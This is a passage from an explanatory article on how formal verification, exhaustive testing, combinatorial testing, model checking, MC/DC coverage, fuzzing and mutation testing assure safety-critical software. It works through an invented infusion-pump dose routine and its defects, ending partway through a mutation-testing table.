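# How far formal verification and exhaustive testing assure safety-critical software against defects

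## What has to be shown before safety-critical software is trusted

Safety-critical software can kill or injure people if it malfunctions. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, shuts down nuclear reactors and sets how fast a pump delivers a drug into a vein. Before such software goes into service, somebody, usually a regulator, has to judge whether it is good enough, and its builders offer two main kinds of evidence. Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Exhaustive testing covers every possible input, and every possible state if the program keeps state. Formal verification means proving, with a machine-checked argument, that a mathematical model of the program satisfies a formal specification, which is a precise statement in logic or mathematics of what the program must do.

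### The dose routine

An infusion pump, the bedside device that delivers a drug at a controlled rate, is a convenient example because its critical calculation fits in a few lines. In the invented routine below, a nurse enters the prescribed dose (micrograms per kilogram of body weight per hour), the patient's weight (in tenths of a kilogram) and the concentration of the drug (micrograms per millilitre). Each input is an unsigned 16-bit integer, a whole number from 0 to 65,535. The routine returns an infusion rate in tenths of a millilitre per hour and an alarm signal. The cap, MAX_RATE, is 200, or 20.0 millilitres per hour.

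```
dose_routine(dose, weight, concentration):
    alarm := false
    if weight = 0 or concentration = 0:
        rate := 0
        alarm := true
    else:
        rate := (dose * weight) div concentration
        if rate > MAX_RATE:
            rate := MAX_RATE
            alarm := true
    return rate, alarm
```

Here `div` is division rounded down to a whole number. For a 70 kg adult on a dose of 20 with a concentration of 1,000, the routine computes 20 × 700 div 1,000 = 14, so the pump runs at 1.4 millilitres per hour and the alarm stays off. If the concentration is 50, the formula gives 280, so the routine cuts the rate to 200 and raises the alarm. If the weight or concentration is zero, it stops the flow and raises the alarm. The routine stores nothing between calls.

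### Defects, failures, and who decides what is right

A defect is a mistake in software, or in its requirements, that can make the system behave wrongly. A failure is an occasion when the running system does behave wrongly. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is the source of much of the field's vocabulary. It calls a defect a "fault" and uses "error" for what comes between the fault and the failure, a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.

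A defect can exist for a long time without causing a failure. If the programmer forgets to check for a zero concentration, the defect has no effect until somebody leaves that field at zero. Some errors never surface. If a faulty multiplication produces a rate of 900 instead of 700, the cap reduces either rate to 200, so nobody watching the pump can tell the difference.

Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish two ways a system can fail. It can depart from its functional specification, or the specification can fail to describe adequately what the system was for. The dose routine, as printed above, can fail in the second way. For a newborn of 3 kg on the same dose of 20 and the same concentration of 1,000, the right rate is 0.06 millilitres per hour. The routine computes 20 × 30 div 1,000, which is 0, so the baby gets no drug and no alarm sounds. Suppose the specification for nonzero weights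 and concentrations reads "dose times weight divided by concentration, rounded down to a tenth of a millilitre per hour, and never above the cap, with an alarm only when the cap applies". The code meets that specification, so a proof against it would succeed, and every test that took its expected answers from it would pass.

Verification usually means checking a program against its specification, and validation means checking that the specification itself is right, but not everyone uses the terms this way. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, uses "verification" for checking that each phase of development meets the requirements set by the phase before. It uses "validation" for testing and evaluating the integrated hardware and software against their functional, performance and interface requirements. A pump could pass validation in that sense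 and still give the newborn too little if the requirements called for rounding down. A reader who sees "verified and validated" in a supplier's document should therefore find out what the supplier checked, and against what.

Testing has a similar problem, because a test needs an oracle, meaning whatever decides whether the output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveyed several hundred publications and found that automating this judgement had received much less attention than generating inputs. A formal specification can serve as an oracle. Some failures can be recognised without one, since a crash is nearly always wrong whatever the program is for, but a pump can run at the wrong rate without crashing. According to the survey, the last resort for most industrial testing is a person checking outputs by hand. If that person uses a spreadsheet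 that rounds the same way as the software, the newborn's zero will look correct.

### How reliable is reliable enough

Regulators do not ask for proof that a system will never fail. They ask that failures be rare, and rarer the more harm they do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on airliner systems, grades failure conditions by their effects:

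- A "major" condition, such as a significant loss of safety margin, may have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less.
- For a "hazardous" one, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, the figure is 10⁻⁷.
- For a "catastrophic" one, with multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, it is 10⁻⁹, or once in a billion flight hours. No single failure may cause it, either.

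The FAA calls a function "safety-critical" if its failure when required would be catastrophic, which is narrower than everyday usage. A pump that can kill one patient at a time would not qualify on the severity scale used for aircraft, but hospital staff would still call it safety-critical.

A limit of one failure per billion hours is reasonable for a system used across a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life (roughly 10⁸ flight hours in total). That is the risk from only one of many systems on board. They also cite stricter requirements elsewhere, including 10⁻¹² failures per hour for a safety-critical processor on urban trains.

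A reactor's shutdown system acts only when the plant drifts towards danger, so engineers state its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed, rather than a failure rate per hour. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the requirement as 10⁻³ for the software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. This figure can't be compared directly with the aviation figure, which is per hour. If a plant needed the system once a year, 10⁻³ per demand would mean an average of one missed shutdown in a thousand years, or about 10⁻⁷ per hour. The plant also did not depend on the computer alone, as the UK Parliament's *Sizewell B* record describes plans for a secondary protection system that was not computer-based.

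ONR treats a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand as the best that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system, and is openly sceptical of stronger claims. Without a sufficiently robust justification, it wants the claim limited to about 3 × 10⁻¹, which credits the system with working roughly two times in three.

Littlewood argues that software failures can be given probabilities because nobody knows when the next input that triggers a defect will arrive. The uncertainty lies in the program's environment, since software does not wear out and a program that mishandles an input will generally mishandle it every time. A reliability figure therefore applies to a program in a particular environment. The dose routine's rounding defect might show every day in neonatal intensive care but never on an adult ward, even with identical code.

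How aviation's 10⁻⁹ figure applies to software is not fully settled. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the requirement, as it stood in 1993, excluded software faults. They thought this unreasonable wherever the rest of the risk analysis is quantitative, but they also concluded that no method then available, including long failure-free testing, could confirm such a level for complex software. The FAA today accepts "development assurance" for complex systems, a disciplined process of defining, reviewing and checking requirements and designs, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. This is a sensible response to the difficulty, but it is different evidence from a measured failure rate, and quoting 10⁻⁹ as if it had been observed in the software confuses the two.

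### The chain from intent to hardware

A defect can enter at any step between what a clinician wants and what reaches the patient's vein. People turn the clinician's intention into written requirements, and perhaps the requirements into a formal specification. A programmer turns those into source code, and a compiler turns the source code into machine code. The machine code runs on hardware, which acts on the nurses, tubing and patients around it.

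| Step | What could go wrong with the pump |
|---|---|
| Intent to requirements | Nobody writes down that the pump must also serve newborns, who need very low rates. |
| Requirements to formal specification | "Alarm if the rate exceeds the cap" becomes a formula about the rate *after* capping, which never exceeds it. |
| Specification to source code | The programmer leaves out the check for a zero concentration. |
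| Source code to machine code | Whole numbers become 16-bit ones, and 100 × 700 comes out as 4,464 instead of 70,000. |
| Machine code to hardware | A memory bit flips just after the routine has applied the cap. |
| Hardware to environment | The nurse types in the concentration of a different syringe. |

Every method of assurance covers some of these steps and assumes the rest. A proof about the source code covers the step from specification to source for every input, but it assumes that the specification is right, that the compiler preserves the program's meaning and that the processor behaves as its manual describes. Tests on a finished pump have the advantage of exercising the source, the compiler's output, the hardware and some of the environment together, but their results hold only for the inputs tried, and only as far as the oracle was right. Neither method covers the top row of the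 table, though conversations with neonatal nurses might.

Avižienis and colleagues observe that developers need software tools to build and check anything complex, that those tools must be dependable too, and that the same is true of the tools used to build and check them. A person judging the pump can't trace this chain to its end, but they can ask which steps each piece of evidence covers and what supports the other steps.

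### Two old limits

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) gave the best-known warning about program testing, that it can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He based this on a calculation about his university's computer, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible set of tests therefore covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones.

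Taken literally, Dijkstra's remark is too strong. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by trying them all. Dijkstra knew his multiplier had finitely many inputs, but his objection was that testing them all would take 10,000 years. He concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box, so one has to look inside and reason from its structure. He also wanted more than sampling because, if each of N components is correct with probability p, the probability that the whole program is correct is something like pᴺ. With a thousand components at 99.9% each, that is about 37%.

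Reasoning from a program's structure also has a limit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can take any program with any input and always answer correctly whether the program will eventually stop. If one existed, somebody could write a program that ran the procedure on itself and then did the opposite of the procedure's answer. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. "Never returns a rate above 200" is such a property. Computer scientists call these questions undecidable.

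The theorems rule out a single method that settles the question for all programs, but a particular program can still be proved correct, and a regulator has a particular program to judge. Dijkstra proved that a simple search loop stops, provided the item it searches for exists, because after each pass every value examined so far has failed the condition, so the loop cannot run past the first value that meets it. The dose routine has no loop, so it stops. The rate it returns is 0, MAX_RATE, or a number that has just failed the test `rate > MAX_RATE`, so it is never above the cap. Undecidability does rule out full automation. A tool that accepts every program and never gives a wrong answer must, on some programs, stop without an answer or run forever. A person then has to supply the missing step or write the program in a way that is easier to reason about.

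## When every input can be tested, and when it cannot

Dijkstra objected to exhaustive testing because nobody could finish it, so the first step in judging a piece of software is to calculate how long testing every case would take. The number of cases is two raised to the total number of bits in everything that can affect the output, and dividing it by the number of tests per second gives the time. The dose routine takes three 16-bit inputs and keeps no state between calls, so it has 2⁴⁸ cases, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. At a million tests a second, one processor core needs about nine years. Because the tests don't depend on each other, a thousand cores can finish them in about three days, which is reasonable for a routine that could kill a patient.

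A rate of a million tests a second is realistic only if checking the answers takes almost no time. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests done at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on a control algorithm already in service. The software alone could run about a million cases a second on each core. With the test oracle switched on, the rate fell to 320 a second, because the oracle was an executable formal specification that had to work out the expected answer for each case. At that rate, testing every input to the dose routine would take a thousand cores about 28 years.

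| What varies | Bits | Cases | One core, a million tests a second | One core, 320 tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 8-bit integers and three yes/no flags | 27 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 2 minutes | 5 days |
| One 32-bit number | 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 72 minutes | 5 months |
| The dose routine | 48 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 9 years | 28,000 years |
| Two 32-bit numbers | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 580,000 years | 1.8 billion years |
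| The dose routine with 32 bits of memory | 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 billion years | 120 trillion years |

Designers can often reduce the number of cases by restricting the inputs. Suppose the pump's entry screen rejects weights above 300 kg, doses above 1,000, and any concentration other than the twenty that the pharmacy stocks. That leaves about 60 million cases, which would take a minute to test at the higher speed and about two days at the lower. The test results then apply only as long as the screen blocks all other inputs. A defect in the screen, or a new concentration added later, would expose the routine to inputs that were never tested.

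### Memory, sequences and threads

Suppose a later version of the routine adds each rate to a 32-bit running total, which the pump displays. The pump's behavior then depends on the total as well as the inputs, so there are 2⁸⁰ cases, and testing them all would take about 38 million years even at a billion tests a second. This assumes that the tester can set the total directly and check its new value after each call. A tester who can only press the pump's buttons has to reach each state through a sequence of inputs, and two calls in a row have 2⁹⁶ possible combinations of inputs. Many of the states may never arise in use, but establishing which ones requires an analysis of the program.

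Threads, the parts of a program that run concurrently, multiply the count again. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways, because choosing which ten of the twenty slots belong to the first thread fixes the order. A third thread of ten steps raises the number to more than 5.5 trillion. The dose routine reads the concentration twice, once to check that it isn't zero and once to divide by it. If the keypad's thread can change that value in memory, a nurse who clears the field between the two reads causes a division by zero despite the check. Testing all 2⁴⁸ inputs on a single thread would never reveal this. Timing also matters, because a key press or a sensor signal can arrive at any instant. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, mention the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complex series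 of events left critical processes deadlocked, each waiting for another.

Redundant copies of a reactor's digital control system can fail together because they share a defect, which is known as common-cause failure. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance for the commission's own reviewers, testing alone can rule this out if it covers every combination and sequence of inputs, every executable logic path and every transition between modes. The testers must also check all the outputs, and the system they test must accurately represent the one the plant will install. According to the same guidance, digital control systems cannot be fully tested, apart from a few relatively simple designs. Elks, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Preliminary Results of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study* that such testing had "never proven to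 be practical".

### Complete runs

The best-documented exhaustive tests are of mathematical functions that take a single 32-bit floating-point number. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single Precision* (Zimmermann, 2020) tested such functions from the GNU and Intel libraries on all 4,278,190,080 finite values of the format. It compared their results with those of MPFR, a slower library that guarantees correct rounding, which means it returns the closest number the format can hold.

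Lim and Nagarakatte (2021), in *RLIBM-32*, built ten math functions, confirmed that they round correctly for every input, and counted how often established libraries do not. GNU's 32-bit base-10 logarithm rounded incorrectly for about 30 million inputs. Rounding the answer from GNU's more precise 64-bit version to 32 bits still gave a wrong result for exactly one input. That error is tiny, but a million random tests would have had about one chance in 4,300 of finding it.

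Such functions can no longer be tested exhaustively once they take a second argument. Zimmermann's search leaves out the power function, which takes two numbers and so has about 2⁶⁴ cases. According to *Float Parsing Tests*, the Rust programming language's tests for converting decimal text into numbers are also exhaustive only up to 32 bits. For anything larger, they rely on fuzzing, which means very many automatically generated inputs. The test bench in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025) lets the user choose between an exhaustive run and one that tests values at even intervals across the number format, lasting roughly seconds, minutes, hours or days.

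Exhaustive tests of safety-critical software are harder to find. From the measured rate of 320 cases a second, Ashmore projected that a 32-core machine could test every combination of three 8-bit integers and three flags within a day (the arithmetic gives under four hours), and concluded that exhaustive testing of "meaningful algorithms" was feasible. Ashmore does not report testing the in-service algorithm on every input.

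Ashmore also proposed testing only the inputs that call for a safety action, if there are few enough of them. The dose routine must stop the flow whenever the weight or the concentration is zero. About 8.6 billion of its inputs meet that condition, and one core running a million tests a second could finish them in under two and a half hours. Passing would show that the pump always stops when either value is zero. The test would not detect needless stops, and Ashmore points out that a safety argument has to deal with needless interventions too.

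### One input to stand for many

When there are too many inputs to test them all, testers pick some to represent the rest. An equivalence class is a set of inputs that the program is supposed to treat alike, so one test can stand for all of them. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the example of a controller whose other inputs have no effect while its power is off, so all power-off cases belong to one class. The dose routine's code suggests four classes: a zero weight, a zero concentration, a rate within the cap and a rate above it.

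Now suppose that the multiplication keeps only 16 bits of its result, as in one of the defects listed earlier. A tester who tries the 70 kg adult on a dose of 20, at concentrations of 1,000 and 50, still gets the right rates of 14 and 200, because the product is 14,000 and fits. If the tests for each kind of zero are added, all four classes pass. But the tester has assumed that all inputs in a class behave alike, and with this defect they don't. At a dose of 100 and a concentration of 1,000, the product wraps round to 4,464, and the pump delivers 0.4 millilitres per hour instead of 7.0, with no alarm.

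*Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021) derives a test suite from a reference model of a robot's safety controller. Passing the suite amounts to a proof that the code behaves like the model, but only if the code has the same number of control states as the model and the same guards, which are the conditions that decide which transition it takes. The method confirms both by analysing the source code, so the proof depends on that analysis as well as on the tests.

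### Combinations of a few factors

Combinatorial testing assumes that few defects need many unusual conditions at once. The tester picks a handful of values for each input and covers every combination of values for every set of *t* inputs. When *t* = 2, this is called pairwise testing. Kuhn and colleagues considered a device with 20 inputs of 10 values each. It has 10²⁰ possible combinations, but about 20,000 tests can cover every four-way combination, because each test covers one combination for each of the 4,845 sets of four inputs.

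Pairwise testing can miss the defect in the dose routine. If the tester uses doses of 0, 20 and 100, weights of 0, 30 and 700, and concentrations of 0, 50 and 1,000, nine tests are enough to cover every pair of values. Only a dose of 100 with a weight of 700 overflows 16 bits, and one of the nine tests must contain that pair. That test exposes the defect if its concentration is 50 or 1,000, but if the concentration is 0, the routine stops the flow before multiplying anything and all nine tests pass. Three-way testing would catch the defect, though here that means running all 27 combinations. If the tester had chosen 20 as the largest dose, *t*-way testing would have missed the defect for every value of *t*.

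The evidence for the guess comes from failure records, many of them gathered by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST):

- Among recalls of software-controlled medical devices, Kuhn and colleagues report that pairwise testing could have detected 97% of the flaws. The most complex one needed four conditions.
- In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and no failure needed more than six.
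- On NASA's Remote Agent, software that planned a spacecraft's operations, pairwise testing did less well. Kuhn and Reilly (2002) give its detection rate as 88% for correctness and convergence bugs but only 50% for engine interface bugs.

Elks and colleagues got a similar result from tests on a real pressure sensor, using code that had been used in a drone autopilot for years. For one function, 48 pairwise tests exposed two defects, and 7,776 five-way tests found no more. More recently, *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 295,624 test suites on open-source projects and found that a measure of how many value combinations a suite covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults.

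This is good evidence that combinatorial tests find many defects for the effort they take, but weaker evidence about what defects remain afterwards. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls gave enough detail to count the conditions, and Wallace and Kuhn note in *Lessons from 342 Medical Device Failures* that none of the 342 failures had caused a death or injury. A defect that needs eight conditions may also be missing from the records because nobody has triggered it yet. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for real-time software and other software that depends on sequences of events. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls four-way to six-way testing "effectively exhaustive", but adds "within reason!" and says it is not guaranteed to find every defect. If a pump supplier's document describes testing as "effectively exhaustive", readers should ask which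 values the testers chose.

### Searching without running

Bounded model checking covers all the inputs at once by treating the program as a logic problem. The tool copies out the body of each loop a fixed number of times, translates the result into a formula, and adds the condition that some required property fails. A solver then searches for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds form a failing test case. If it proves that none exist, no run within the bound can violate the property. The dose routine has no loops, so a single query could cover all 2⁴⁸ inputs, and a search for inputs where the 16-bit product changes the rate would find a case like the one above. The solver may still run out of time, because formulas with multiplication and division are hard to solve.

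The method does not check anything beyond the bound. Suppose that once a second the pump calls the version of the routine that keeps a running total. At the maximum rate of 200, the total overflows 32 bits after about 21 million calls, or 249 days. A check that starts from zero and follows a thousand calls will miss the overflow. Starting from an arbitrary total would expose it, but could also raise false alarms about states that the pump can never reach. For many loops, the tool can also check that the bound is large enough, and then the result is a full proof. No bound is large enough for a pump's main loop, however, because it runs until somebody switches the pump off.

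The same solvers can also generate tests. *CBMC* (2023), a paper on a bounded model checker for the C language, uses the tool to generate test inputs that exercise specified parts of the code for a drone autopilot's climb controller.

### Agreement with the oracle

Testing every input establishes that the program agrees with its oracle on all of them. The value of that result depends on where the oracle came from. MPFR is a good oracle because it is a separate library that works to higher precision, so it is unlikely to share a rounding mistake with the function under test. Elks and colleagues had to write their own oracle, coding the expected calculation from the sensor's requirements and running it after each test. Such an oracle is a second version of the program, and it can reproduce any mistake in the requirements.

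Suppose the hospital prescribes a drug in micrograms per kilogram per minute, but the pump's requirements specify the dose per hour, and both the routine and its oracle follow the requirements. A 50 kg patient prescribed a dose of 4 needs 12 millilitres per hour at a concentration of 1,000 micrograms per millilitre. The routine and the oracle both give 0.2. All 2⁴⁸ cases pass, and the patient gets a sixtieth of the prescribed dose.

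A tester can run some checks without knowing the correct rate, such as confirming that the rate never exceeds the cap, or that doubling both the dose and the concentration leaves it unchanged. The second check would catch the overflow in the 16-bit multiplication. At a weight of 700, raising the dose from 50 to 100 and the concentration from 1,000 to 2,000 should leave the rate at 35, but the overflow makes it 2. Neither check would catch the wrong unit, because a rate sixty times too low stays under the cap and doesn't change when the dose and the concentration both double.

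## What full test coverage leaves undetected

Most safety-critical programs have too many possible inputs to test them all, so developers need another rule for when to stop testing. They usually use structural coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests have exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) says this is partly because nobody had managed to define an objective test measure of software quality.

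Suppose that a later version of the pump lets a nurse override the high-rate alarm, and also sounds the alarm when the flow sensor fails. Once the routine has calculated a rate, it runs these lines:

```
if (rate > MAX_RATE and not overridden) or sensor_fault:
    alarm := true
if rate > MAX_RATE:
    rate := MAX_RATE
```

The first line contains a decision built from three conditions: whether the rate is too high, whether a nurse has overridden the alarm, and whether the sensor has failed. Coverage criteria differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise it:

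- Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. A single test with a rate of 280, no override and no sensor fault is enough.
- Decision coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false. Adding a test with a rate of 14 achieves this, but both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the override and the sensor.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision's outcome independently, while the other conditions stay the same.

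### Four tests instead of eight

Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations. MC/DC needs only four of them here:

| Test | Rate too high | Overridden | Sensor fault | Correct alarm | Conditions it helps demonstrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | off | rate, sensor fault |
| 2 | yes | no | no | on | rate, override |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | off | override |
| 4 | no | no | yes | on | sensor fault |

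Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the rate, and the alarm changes, which shows that the rate affects it. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for the override, and tests 1 and 4 for the sensor. These tests catch several likely programming mistakes. Typing `or` instead of `and` would make the alarm sound in test 1, and leaving out `not` would keep it silent in test 2.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, in the software of five pieces of airborne equipment on two aircraft models, about 81% of the 20,256 logical expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

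This saving is one reason aviation rules ask for MC/DC. Under DO-178B (since replaced by DO-178C), which most developers of airborne software followed to get FAA approval, software at levels A to C needs statement coverage, and levels A and B also need decision coverage. Only level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, also needs MC/DC. According to Hayhurst and colleagues, legend has it that some people wanted every combination tested at level A, and MC/DC offered much of the benefit at a practical cost. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

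Developers also measure coverage to find code that should not be there. DO-178B calls for developers to write tests from the requirements and then measure which code those tests exercised. Suppose an engineer left a branch in a medical pump's software, for workshop use, that turns off all alarms when the dose is 9,999. No requirement mentions the branch, so a test is unlikely to trigger it, but the coverage report will show that it never ran.

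### Defects that pass all four tests

Suppose the tester reuses the 70 kg adult from the earlier examples, with a normal rate of 14 and a high rate of 280. A pump can then pass all four tests, with 100% MC/DC, and still have any of the following defects.

The alarm threshold may be slightly wrong. If the programmer typed 210 instead of 200, 14 is still below the threshold and 280 still above it, but a calculated rate of 205 would be too high and not set off the alarm. Hayhurst and colleagues make the same point about a check that an altitude exceeds 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC, but they would pass with the threshold almost anywhere in between. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing just below, at and just above the limit, which for the pump means rates of 199, 200 and 201.

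The logic may be wrong in one of the four combinations that MC/DC left out. An "exclusive or" is true when exactly one of its two sides is true. If the programmer used it instead of the final `or`, all four tests would still pass, because none of them combines a high rate with a sensor fault. But the alarm would not sound when both happen at once.

The tests also miss the 16-bit overflow, because the tester's inputs are too small to trigger it. For the same patient, a dose of 100 and a concentration of 300 should give a rate of 233 and sound the alarm. The overflow changes the rate to 14, which is normal, so the alarm does not sound.

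Timing defects are harder to see in a coverage report. Suppose the pump checks the alarm once a second, and a loose connector makes the sensor's thread raise `sensor_fault` for only a tenth of a second each time. Most of these faults will start and end between checks, so the pump will miss them. Test 4 doesn't reveal this because the tester sets the flag before calling the routine, so the routine always finds it. MC/DC depends only on the value of each condition when the program evaluates the decision, so a fault that has already cleared doesn't affect the coverage result.

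Coverage can depend on how the programmer lays out the logic. Suppose the code computes `rate > MAX_RATE and not overridden` on one line, stores the result, and combines it with `sensor_fault` on the next. Tests 2, 3 and 4 now give full MC/DC for each line separately, so the tester can drop test 1. But those three tests would also pass if the programmer had left out the rate check, and the alarm would then sound at every rate unless a nurse had overridden it. Hayhurst and colleagues give a similar example and warn that achieving MC/DC for each part does not always achieve it for the whole. NASA's software engineering handbook sensibly advises rewriting requirements, where possible, to avoid decisions with several conditions, but spreading the same logic over more lines doesn't make the pump safer.

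### Code that nobody wrote

A coverage percentage measures only the code that exists. Suppose the pump must also sound its alarm when a detector finds air in the line, and the programmer forgets this. The correct decision would have four conditions and need at least five tests, but the code has only three conditions, so the coverage tool reports 100% after four tests. No coverage criterion can reveal such a fault of omission, because there is no line for the tool to mark as untested.

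A test written from the requirements can reveal a requirement that the code does not implement. If the requirements mention air in the line, a tester can simulate an air bubble and notice that the alarm stays silent. Hayhurst and colleagues quote official answers to questions about DO-178B that explain why tests written from the code are no substitute. Such tests cannot find an unimplemented requirement, and their writers tend to take whatever the code does as the expected result. The same risk arises when a language model writes tests from the code.

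If the requirements don't mention air in the line either, requirements-based tests will miss it too. A reviewer who receives a coverage figure should therefore ask for the list linking each requirement to its tests, and ask clinicians whether anything is missing from it.

### Evidence on coverage and fault detection

Tests often run faulty code without exposing the defect. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real defects that the developers of five Java programs had fixed. They compared 480 pairs of test suites, each from before and after the developers added or strengthened a test to expose one of the defects. In 258 pairs, or 54%, the change did not increase statement coverage. The earlier tests had missed all of these defects, so 54% is not the share of all defects that coverage misses.

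Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) reported the best-known sceptical result in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs by drawing at random from the developers' own tests, with 1,000 suites at each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on), and measured how many planted errors each suite detected. When they ignored size, suites with higher coverage detected far more errors, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95 (1 would mean that coverage ranked the suites in exactly the same order as detection did). Among suites of the same size, the correlation was always lower. It fell to essentially zero for the date library Joda Time but stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted detection no better than statement coverage did.

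Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested that the MC/DC requirement in DO-178B may increase costs without necessarily improving quality. Their data can't support much of a conclusion about avionics, because they measured modified condition coverage, which is similar to MC/DC, and even the developers' complete test suites reached only 9% to 70% of it. They acknowledge that a relationship between coverage and test effectiveness might appear only at very high coverage, which level A software must have.

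Gopinath and colleagues (2014), in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, asked how well coverage helps a developer judge the one test suite they usually have, and reached a more favourable result. They compared suites across many open-source projects and found that statement coverage predicted the detection of planted errors better than block, branch or path coverage did.

In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) tried to settle the disagreement. They argue that holding suite size fixed is a mistake. Developers add tests to exercise more behaviour, not to reach a set number, and this increases both the suite's size and its coverage. Holding size fixed therefore removes much of the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

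Their own experiment used 231 real defects. For each one, they picked tests at random from the developers' suite and kept only those that covered something new. On average, the resulting suites detected more defects than purely random suites of the same size. This result supports using coverage to choose the next test, but it is much weaker evidence of how many defects remain once coverage reaches 100%, which the person judging the pump needs to know.

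### SQLite

SQLite, a database library built into a great many devices and applications, is an unusually well-documented example of software with full MC/DC. It has about 590 times as much test code as library code. According to SQLite's *TH3* page, its developers designed a set of tests to support DO-178B because of interest from avionics manufacturers. They reached 100% MC/DC in July 2009 and have tested every release since that August to the same standard. The 100% figure covers the core library but not extensions such as full-text search.

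American Fuzzy Lop, a new kind of fuzzer, appeared in 2014. It records which paths the program takes, keeps any input that produces new behaviour, and alters it further. SQLite's developers report that it was good at finding obscure bugs. Most were failures of internal checks, but it also found "a fair number of crash bugs" and a few wrong results. Manuel Rigger later built fuzzers designed to detect wrong answers and found many more, mostly in unusual type conversions. Five years of full MC/DC had not removed these defects, even though the tests exercised every branch in the core library in both directions.

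SQLite's developers also describe a conflict between the two methods. Defensive code checks for conditions that should never occur, such as a zero concentration in the pump when the entry screen already blocks zeros. No test that goes through the screen can trigger that check, so the easiest way to reach 100% coverage is to delete it. A defect in the screen could then cause a division by zero. The developers keep their defensive checks and mark them so that the coverage tool ignores them. During most other testing, the program stops if a marked check gives the unexpected result.

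The developers also compensate for the limits of coverage by putting markers in the source code to confirm that tests have tried the values on both sides of a boundary. They rerun the tests on the program as users will receive it, because measuring coverage makes the compiler produce different code and because they have found bugs in three major compilers over the years.

The library's developers still consider full coverage worthwhile for such widely used code, because it lets them change one part without fear of breaking another. When a fuzzer finds a problem, they can fix it quickly with little risk of adding a new one. However, most of the computing time they spend on testing now goes to fuzzing.

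A fuzzer with a suitable oracle would quickly find the pump's 16-bit overflow, because nearly every input drawn at random from the full 16-bit range should raise the alarm but doesn't. A fuzzer that detects only crashes would never find it.

### Planting errors on purpose

Mutation testing checks whether the tests would fail if the code were wrong. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as `>=` in place of `>`. It then runs the tests on each mutant, which is "killed" if any test fails. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that a test could kill.

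Here are six mutants of the pump's code, run against the four MC/DC tests with rates of 14 and 280:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| `and` becomes `or` in the alarm decision | killed by test 1 |
| `or` becomes `and` in the alarm decision | killed by test 2 |
| `not` disappears | killed by test 2 |
| `>` becomes `>=` in the alarm decision | survives |
| `MAX_RATE` becomes `MAX_RATE + 1` in the alarm decision | survives |
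| `>` becomes `>=` in the line that applies the cap | no test can kill it |

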